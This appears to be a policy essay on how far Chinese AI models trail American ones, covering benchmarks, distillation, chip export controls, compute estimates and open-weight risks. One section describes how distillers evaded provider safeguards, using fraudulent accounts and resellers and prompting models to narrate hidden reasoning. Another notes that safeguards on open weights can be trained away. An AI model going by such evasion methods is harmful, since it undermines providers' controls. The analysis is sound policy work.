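K3's results follow much the same pattern. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 scored 57 on an index of nine evaluations by the company Artificial Analysis, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a harder test by the British and American institutes, in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American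 models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

Irregular release dates also make the gap hard to measure. Suppose an American company releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 112 in July, and a Chinese model scores 106 in September. The gap is eight months if measured from the January model and two months if measured from the July model. A straight line between the two American models reaches 106 in April, which gives a gap of five months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines like this. This method is the least arbitrary, but with only a few models a year it can't reliably distinguish a four-month gap from a six-month one.

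Developers may also tune a model to well-known tests. thezvi thinks K3's benchmark results overstate its practical usefulness, partly because Moonshot reported all of them at maximum effort, where K3 typically generates far more text than Fable or Sol did in similar tests. Private tests are harder to prepare for, but outsiders can't check them. A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* said that DeepSeek did especially badly on two tests that only CAISI can run. The commenter thought DeepSeek was probably weaker on unfamiliar tasks, but could see why a suspicious reader would blame CAISI, the American examiner.

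All these figures compare public models. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) points out that the rankings of K3 left out Anthropic's unreleased Mythos. Anthropic already had Mythos in February, according to a comment in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, but didn't sell a public model of the same class until June. A Chinese company four months behind the public model could be about eight months behind Anthropic's own researchers, if the Chinese company released its models as soon as they were ready. Unreleased models matter most for recursive self-improvement, since a company can use them in its own research, while public models matter more for misuse.

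The estimates for K3 are also several months old. OpenAI has since produced GPT-6 Astra, which took over a test network that GPT-5.6 Sol never could. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### Ideas, people and published models

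Chinese companies make many of their own advances. Moonshot developed a new way for the later layers of a neural network to use the results of earlier ones. This design matched the performance of the standard one with 20% less training compute, which is equivalent to having 25% more chips for training. Moonshot published the method, so American companies can use it too.

A company can also learn from a rival without reading anything it publishes. When a release succeeds, other companies learn which approach is worth trying, as Arbel and Tokson observed of OpenAI's first reasoning model. Those companies may already have been close to the same idea, so it is often hard to tell copying from independent discovery.

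Employers can forbid departing researchers to take documents, but the researchers still take their knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89%. If more Chinese researchers stay at home or return, Chinese companies gain their skills and, in some cases, their experience with American methods.

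Open-weight models help followers most directly, because a company can start from someone else's finished model. Here too, American and Chinese companies each benefit from the other's work. According to Xinhua, China's commerce ministry says some American companies have disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models.

### Distillation step by step

In the original form of distillation, from 2015, a weaker "student" model learned to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model gave to every possible answer. Today the student usually learns only from the teacher's written answers, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes as training on synthetic data.

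A developer writes questions that cover the skill it wants its model to learn. It sends them to the stronger model, collects the answers and throws out the poor ones. Then it trains its own model to predict the remaining answers, which makes that model more likely to respond to similar questions in the same way.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

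Distillation works well for skills that a developer can demonstrate with examples, such as writing code or planning how several AI agents should divide a task. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, step-by-step reasoning is the most valuable of these skills because it is the most expensive to build. Beren (2026) explains in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that examples from a frontier model give the student model a good starting point for learning to reason.

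Distillation works less well for copying a model's full range of abilities, and it still requires compute. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in April that distilled abilities may not hold up over time. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

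A distilled model also learns little about tasks that its teacher model refuses to do. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. This is plausible because the safeguards on public American models block many hacking requests, so a distiller would collect few good examples. If so, safeguards against misuse also slow the spread of the abilities they cover.

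### The accusation of September 2026

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train two generations of its Kimi model.

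The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes how the companies allegedly avoided detection. They opened fraudulent accounts and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying data. When an American company blocked one route, the Chinese firms' software switched to another. In some prompts, the firms asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to recover reasoning that the developer hides.

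Distillation is difficult to stop without harming ordinary customers. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) likewise stresses that distillation is hard to separate from legitimate use. The agencies recommended that developers share information about suspects and subtly alter the answers those suspects receive. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

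The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of saying that Beijing directed them. The Reuters investigation supports this caution, as it found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but don't direct companies to distil American models.

China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. This is true, and distillation is not itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, and the ministry's defence does not cover the false accounts. A company that distils an open-weight Chinese model does not need to disguise itself. American officials had already complained to Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side said it was open to acting against conduct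 that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

### How much distillation explains

The same official said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren thinks people have greatly exaggerated its effect, and thezvi thinks it clearly contributed to K3 but is nowhere near the whole explanation.

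The timing of K3 supports thezvi on this point. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, withdrew it three days later and restored it on July 1. Customers had access for less than three weeks before Moonshot released K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but not in the long first stage. It could have used older American models for the first stage.

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is the closest available example of a large developer working without distillation. It reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This suggests that distillation helps, but that a large Chinese developer can do without it. Smaller developers may need it more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over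 ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined.

The agencies have good evidence that Chinese companies made a great many queries. They have not shown how much worse the Chinese models would be without the answers, which is what a government planning a slowdown needs to know.

### Would a slowdown slow the followers too?

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that a government should ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, training exercises bought from American suppliers, and the use of American models as research assistants. If these account for much of China's progress, American companies are pulling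 Chinese ones along, as Kokotajlo believes, and would slow them by slowing down.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a rival is L months behind, keeps pace with the leader, and gets a share s of its progress from the leader. The leader then stops. If it also cuts off all copying, the rival has only its own research and needs L / (1 − s) months to catch up. If the leader's existing models and papers remain available, and the help they give shrinks with the remaining gap, as in Gan's model, the time is

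(L / s) × ln(1 / (1 − s))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses a six-month gap.

| Share of the rival's progress that comes from the leader | Months to catch up if copying continues | Months to catch up if copying stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| 25% | 6.9 | 8 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 12 |
| 80% | 12.1 | 30 |

Slowing down without an agreement is more promising if China depends heavily on American models and the government can stop the copying. But if most of China's progress comes from its own engineers, an American pause would probably last only a little longer than the present gap.

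The 30-month figure in the last row is too optimistic, because Chinese companies would keep the answers they had already collected and would put more effort into their own research once they could no longer copy. The share also differs by skill, and may be high for reasoning and low for hacking. Still, the difference between the last two columns is a strong argument for acting against distillation before a slowdown starts. American companies could also keep their newest models for internal use during the slowdown, but they would lose revenue, and outsiders would find it harder to see what those models can do.

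### Open weights bring in everyone else

Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on July 27, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so if American companies pause until Chinese ones catch up, other countries, criminal groups and individuals may catch up at almost the same time.

The British and American institutes' tests show how quickly this can happen. They put K3 in a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had reported the first success by any model only in April. In July, K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

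One success in ten may be enough for a criminal. If that rate is right, ten more attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, though ten trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The network also had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove such safeguards with further training.

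Few people could run K3 at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. But a small company or a criminal group could rent that much hardware.

Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used them to fight off OpenAI's agents in July, and defenders without access to the best closed models may have nothing better. This is a reason to publish most models, but not those whose abilities would do more harm than defenders could prevent in time.

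A slowdown agreement between the United States and China would therefore need a rule about publishing model weights. Without one, a developer in a third country could start from the best Chinese weights and continue from where the two countries had stopped. Such a rule would meet resistance in both countries, because Chinese companies attract users by publishing their weights, and Bessent wants American companies to publish more of theirs.

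### Controlling access to models

In June 2026 the US government tried restricting access to models instead of chips. On June 12, the Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

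The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export wherever it happens. A company that does not know its customers' nationalities has to apply such an order to all of them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, after his department reassessed the risk that the wrong people would get the models. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

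The government can apply this kind of control much faster than chip controls. It cannot take back chips that a Chinese company has already bought, but an American developer can switch off access to a model within hours. The order also interrupted any distillation of Fable 5 while it lasted, but it deprived Anthropic's legitimate customers of the same models and left competing American models on sale.

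A lasting version would have to let ordinary customers back in while keeping distillers out. Developers would have to verify their customers' identities, not just ask their nationality, and require resellers to do the same, because distillers already use fraudulent accounts and resellers. These checks would have to cover more than the heaviest users, since a distiller with 24,000 accounts can keep the usage of each one looking ordinary.

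## Whether chip export controls hold rivals back

A rival that copies American models still needs chips to make full use of them, and China has far less computing power than the United States. But China's best models are only months behind, and nobody knows how much of that gap is due to American export controls.

### What the controls cover

An exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, to sell an advanced AI chip to China. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its score is roughly 15,800. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the controls still apply because the US claims authority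 over foreign goods that depend on American technology.

Other controls make it harder for China to make equivalent chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. In a study of Huawei's AI chip plans, Epoch AI expects TSMC to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC until at least 2030. The United States also restricts high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without enough of it, a fast processor sits idle much of the time.

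Neither set of controls stopped remote use. A Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and send its work there over the internet. The US government began to restrict this in November 2026.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China |
| October–November 2023 | Added more machines and countries, and required licences for Chinese-owned companies outside China |
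| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more machines |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Decided to allow the H20 again |
| December 2025 | Agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 |
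| January 2026 | Set the conditions for H200 licences |
| May 2026 | Reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies abroad still need licences |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The two reversals put few chips into China. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s there in the quarter that ended in July 2025. For the H200, officials began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exporters had to show that American customers would not face shortages, have the chips tested independently in the United States, and make sure buyers screened their remote users. The text in the Federal Register also capped shipments to China and Macau at half the number sold to American users.

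A Council on Foreign Relations commentary warned that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. But China had bought none by April 2026. Forkast reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei.

Some exporters may have thought that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also freed them from older rules on Chinese-owned companies abroad. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, describes the suspicion that Chinese AI companies used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are much better than the H200. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Bureau stated on May 31, 2026 that the licence requirement for such subsidiaries had been in force since November 2023.

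The rule of November 19, 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), closes more of these routes. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Linked data centres count as one. Centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exports of model weights.

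Twelve million units is about 760 H100s. At half their top speed, they would need two to four months to do the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The rule therefore leaves room for small customers but should catch a company that rents enough chips for a frontier training run. A Chinese company might still rent from several unconnected data centres. That would work for experiments and for running finished models, but less well for a large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

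### Three meanings of success

The controls could reduce the number of chips that Chinese companies can use, make Chinese models weaker, or give the United States a longer lead when dangerous systems are about to arrive. They could achieve one of these without the next. For example, a developer with few chips can put most of them into one excellent model and serve few customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year while the United States kept its large advantage in total compute. Controls that weaken Chinese models in 2026 may no longer work by 2032.

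Most news about the controls concerns the number and quality of Chinese chips, but CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that their purpose is to limit China's AI. A government that plans to slow its own companies needs to know, more specifically, how much time the controls will give it once the slowdown begins.

### How much computing power China has

The controls look most successful when judged by chips. Epoch AI found that China's share of the world's AI computing power had been falling and was just over 5% at the end of 2025. Dan Wang's *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency in November 2026, put American capacity at about seven times China's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) used a ratio of nine to one.

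The largest individual data centres differ even more. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment on its roofs to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then worked out which Huawei chips were probably on sale when each building opened. They estimated that the working buildings have the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and the top of that range is still only about 12% of Colossus 2.

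After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This makes it hard to judge a July report that Z.ai had built a one-gigawatt data centre using only Chinese chips. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) says the company had switched on part of it. A full gigawatt would be more than three times the 286 megawatts that Cottier and Bye estimate for Horinger's computers, so much of Z.ai's site was probably still idle or empty. Buildings and electricity are not China's main problem.

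Its main problem is the supply of chips. Anthropic's paper *2028* cites a projection that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Epoch AI's later estimates are similar. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, but Nvidia's are far more powerful. The table gives each company's output in H100 equivalents.

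| Year and assumption | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | 23 million | Under 4% |
| 2028, only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Just under 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much again from smugglers | About 11 million | Nearly 100 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | Nearly 100 million (its 2028 output) | 12–18% |

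High-bandwidth memory is the part that limits chip production in China. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks in late 2024, just before the US restrictions took effect. About a third of the chips that Huawei will make in 2026 use memory from that stockpile or from smugglers, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Half of the chips use a slower kind of memory, which suits only some AI work. Chinese factories supply high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips.

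SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research company, calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. This forecast seems more optimistic about China than Epoch AI's, but the two are compatible because a finished AI chip also needs memory. If both are right, the restrictions on memory hold Huawei back more in the short term than the restrictions on lithography do.

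Bernstein Research projects that Chinese-made chips will rise from 17% of China's market in 2023 to 55% in 2027, and that China's production capacity will exceed its demand by 2028, according to Forkast. The Chinese share can grow even while the total supply of chips shrinks, as it would if Nvidia left and Huawei sold the same number as before. In September 2026, Huawei was still short of chips for its home market and had postponed its sales abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

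### Smuggled and rented chips

These estimates miss some of the chips that Chinese companies use, including the billions of dollars' worth that Lohn says they have smuggled in. At the price MIRI gives for H100s, $1 billion would buy about 32,000, or two-fifths of Horinger's capacity, though smugglers presumably charge more. A few billion dollars' worth would therefore matter a great deal to individual Chinese developers but would not change the national comparison much.

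Huawei also obtained parts by deception. In 2024 it used a shell company to buy about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC, according to Epoch AI. The evidence for the amount of smuggled memory is much weaker. Epoch AI treated unusually high revenue at two distributors as a sign of smuggling and estimated that the smuggled memory was enough for about 150,000 Huawei chips in 2025 and 80,000 in 2026, but it calls these figures highly speculative.

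*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an article from May 2026, says that researchers have a fairly good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how many it uses through cloud services. Cloud companies did not publish the figure or, as far as the author knew, give it to the US government. At the time, no rule limited how much computing power a Chinese customer could rent, even on Nvidia's latest chips.

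Rented chips seem to matter a lot to at least one leading developer. In November 2026, The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed and fall another six months behind every year. If each release improved enough to make up for the longer wait, its newest public model would on average be only about three months older than before. It is unclear from the report which outcome Moonshot expects. The report is still the most direct evidence that controls on remote use could weaken Chinese models, because it comes from a company that would be subject to them.

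### Whether Chinese models are weaker for it

Moonshot had enough chips to bring Kimi K3 close to the best public American models, but not enough to meet demand for it. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within four days of the July release because it was short of computing power. This fits RAND's prediction well. The shortage limited access to the model more visibly than it limited the model's quality.

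A rough calculation shows how surprising the small gap in quality is. Suppose that the leader trains a model by using its largest data centre for several months, and that a rival's largest data centre has r times less capacity. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for that model by a factor of three each year, the rate that MIRI assumes, and the rival's data centre grows by a factor of g each year. The rival can repeat the leader's training run, in the same number of months, after

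ln(r) / ln(3g) years

| How many times larger the leader's data centre is | Delay if the rival's does not grow | Delay if the rival's doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (Colossus 2 and Horinger) | 29 months | 18 months |
| 7 | 21 months | 13 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 7 months |

The actual gap is well below 18 months. American developers rarely devote a whole data centre to one training run, since they also need chips for experiments and customers. Chinese developers rent chips abroad and distil American models, and they also find their own ways to use less computation. The table therefore suggests how far behind Chinese developers might fall if they lost their outside help and American companies concentrated their chips.

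Efficient training is certainly one reason Chinese companies have stayed close to the leaders, and people usually cite it to argue that the controls have failed. But a method that doubles what a developer gets from a thousand chips also doubles what a richer competitor gets from ten thousand, unless the developer keeps it secret, and Moonshot and DeepSeek publish many of their methods. Efficiency helps a follower reach a fixed level of ability, such as expert hacking, with fewer chips. It is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on controls to prevent misuse than against relying on them to preserve a lead.

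DeepSeek has had more success running models on Huawei's chips than training them. When it tried to train its R2 model on the chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. One reason was the software that Chinese chips depend on, which Epoch AI had described in an earlier essay as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Running a finished model is easier, and TechNode reported in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

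Chinese companies may be overcoming the difficulties with training too. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips have begun to power training runs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If these were Ascend 910Cs, the main Huawei chip at Horinger, they would equal about 38,000 H100s. Training a large model on that many chips would be an achievement, although Colossus 2 has roughly thirty times as much capacity.

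### China without the controls

Measuring the effect of the controls on Chinese models requires knowing how good those models would be if China could buy any chip it wanted. Suppose the American lead is seven months. The controls have added six months if China would otherwise have been one month behind, but only one month if it would have been six months behind anyway because American companies started earlier and had more money. Benchmark scores would be the same in both cases. Critics who conclude from the small gap that the controls failed assume it would have been about as small without them.

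Comparing China before and after the controls does not help much in measuring their effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rules of October 2022, and demand for AI chips soared everywhere. Chinese companies also bought large stocks before each new restriction, which delayed its effects. Some of the shortage now also comes from China's own refusal to buy H200s.

If Chinese developers had bought a million H200 chips after the H200 decision and their models had improved faster, that would have been good evidence that the shortage had held them back. As it is, the evidence is indirect. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia when it could, and Moonshot paid to use chips in other countries. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) found Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations of their progress because they lacked compute, though they may have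 had reasons to sound modest. All this suggests that better access to chips would speed Chinese developers up, but it does not show by how many months.

The controls also help Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Developers who use Huawei's chips also find faults in the software, and Huawei can fix them and design its next chips accordingly. Nvidia built much of its advantage this way. According to Geopolitechs, a Huawei executive said as early as August 2025 that Chinese chips had largely overcome the American restrictions. That was an exaggeration, given how little Huawei could produce, but the controls did bring it customers it might have lost to Nvidia.

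Chip controls send customers to Huawei, but controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips it can supply them. If the United States kept the chip controls but stopped enforcing those on machines and memory, it would help Huawei both gain customers and supply them with more chips.

### Knowing where the chips are

Any agreement to slow AI development would have to track large stocks of chips, and export licences already create part of the record needed. The seller has to know who is buying the chips and where they will go. Under the November rule, many data centres outside China also have to find out whether their customers have Chinese parent companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such customer checks, the US government cannot know how China is using American computing power.

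Inspectors could start from these American records, but the records omit smuggled chips and the 1.5 million chips that Huawei expects to make in 2026. They will cover less as Chinese customers rely more on Huawei. The rest of the information would have to come from Huawei, SMIC and their suppliers, and only Beijing could make them provide it. An agreement that let China buy American chips again would improve the records, at least for the chips it covered.

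Satellite images can fill some of the gaps. They are good at finding large data centres but less good at measuring them. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for Horinger is about four times their lowest. An inspector could use the images to show that a site exists and is running, but someone would have to go inside or see reliable records to check whether it has stayed below an agreed number of chips.

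### When the controls matter most

The shortage in China may be worst in 2027. By then Huawei will have used up its stock of foreign memory, and overseas data centres will need licences to keep serving large Chinese customers. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is only beginning to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis's figures, expects it to devote 30,000 wafers a month to this memory by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. More smuggling or more use of slower memory would ease the shortage.

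This timing suits Amodei's plan for a slowdown that begins by 2027. Slowing down uses up American companies' lead in models, but not their lead in chips. Parrack argues that the United States can pace AI because its real advantage over China is its computing power, which will become more valuable as AI takes over more research. With nine times as many chips, a country can run about nine times as many copies of an AI researcher and give them more experiments to do. The strategy works only if American companies keep adding chips during the slowdown and the export controls hold.

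Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and the United States could not. If five American companies shared a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have less than twice the computing power of a single Chinese project. China would find it hard to connect distant data centres for one large training run, but AI researchers could work on separate problems at separate sites. The American advantage would depend partly on whether the US government could get its companies to work together.

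If dangerous capabilities arrive in the 2030s, China may have many more chips by then. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first Ascend chip with two stacked layers of processors in 2030. Stacking lets Huawei fit more transistors into the same area without the lithography machines it cannot buy, and export controls do not cover most of the equipment needed to bond two layers. Stacking more than two would be harder because some of the machines for that are restricted. Nvidia plans to stack more advanced processors two years earlier, so Huawei may still be behind, but the controls could lose much of their value even if Huawei doesn't match Nvidia. If the capacity ratio in the earlier calculation fell from 14 to 3, the delay for a rival whose data centre doubled every year would fall from 18 months to seven.

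By then the controls might even have shortened the American lead, if the customers they sent to Huawei had helped it build an industry faster. A government that expects the danger to arrive late could therefore prefer to sell chips to China and restrict only the machines and memory needed to make them, so that Huawei has to compete with Nvidia for customers. But after China's response to the H200, the United States may no longer have that option.

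## When dangerous capabilities arrive

If China will have many more chips in the 2030s, it matters a lot whether AI becomes dangerous before then. Dangerous capabilities are arriving at different times. AI models can already break into well-defended computer networks. They may already be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, though nobody can safely find out by experiment. They also do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, which could make the other dangers arrive sooner.

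### Hacking

The turning point for hacking was probably April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic first gave the model to selected companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. According to the software vendor Verdent, the model's finds included a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that five million automated tests had missed. The model had also, by itself, combined several weaknesses in the core of Linux into a working attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AISI, found a significant improvement in attacks that take many steps.

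Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI found a large, real jump in exploitation, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and well past GPT-5.5. The gain in finding flaws was unclear, because Anthropic's partners reported many more flaws than usual but were also spending much more money looking for them.

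Seven months is about the average American lead over China. A government that had planned its defences around the trend would have lost that much preparation time because of one model. Intelligence bodies from several countries then warned in June of AI-enabled attacks, saying "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). More than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Some of them sell security products, but OpenAI's next model, Astra, supported their warning. OpenAI said on September 1 that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for hacking, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). In December, AISI reported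 that Astra had taken over a hardened test network.

The United States was able to give defenders a head start without other countries' agreement, but it needs their help to prolong that head start, because a foreign developer can end it by publishing an equally capable model.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) described a problem that is harder to patch. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption used on the internet. Because the flaws are mathematical, not programming mistakes, an organisation can remove them only by switching to a different kind of encryption.

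The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. The US government seemed less sure how large the danger is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two official notices from December 2. Three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency separately called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. These assessments could both be right if the most exposed targets are governments and banks, whose secrets are worth a great deal of effort to an attacker.

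Progress in this field was fast. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how Mythos Preview helped to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use. Less than five months later, the findings concerned cryptography that people rely on every day. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers, so post-quantum schemes are not necessarily safe from AI. However, the December statement says the standards now recommended rest on different mathematics from the kind that was broken.

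Every country can change its own encryption, and a public warning helps China do so as much as it helps Britain. But sharing the details would also help an attacker.

### Biological weapons

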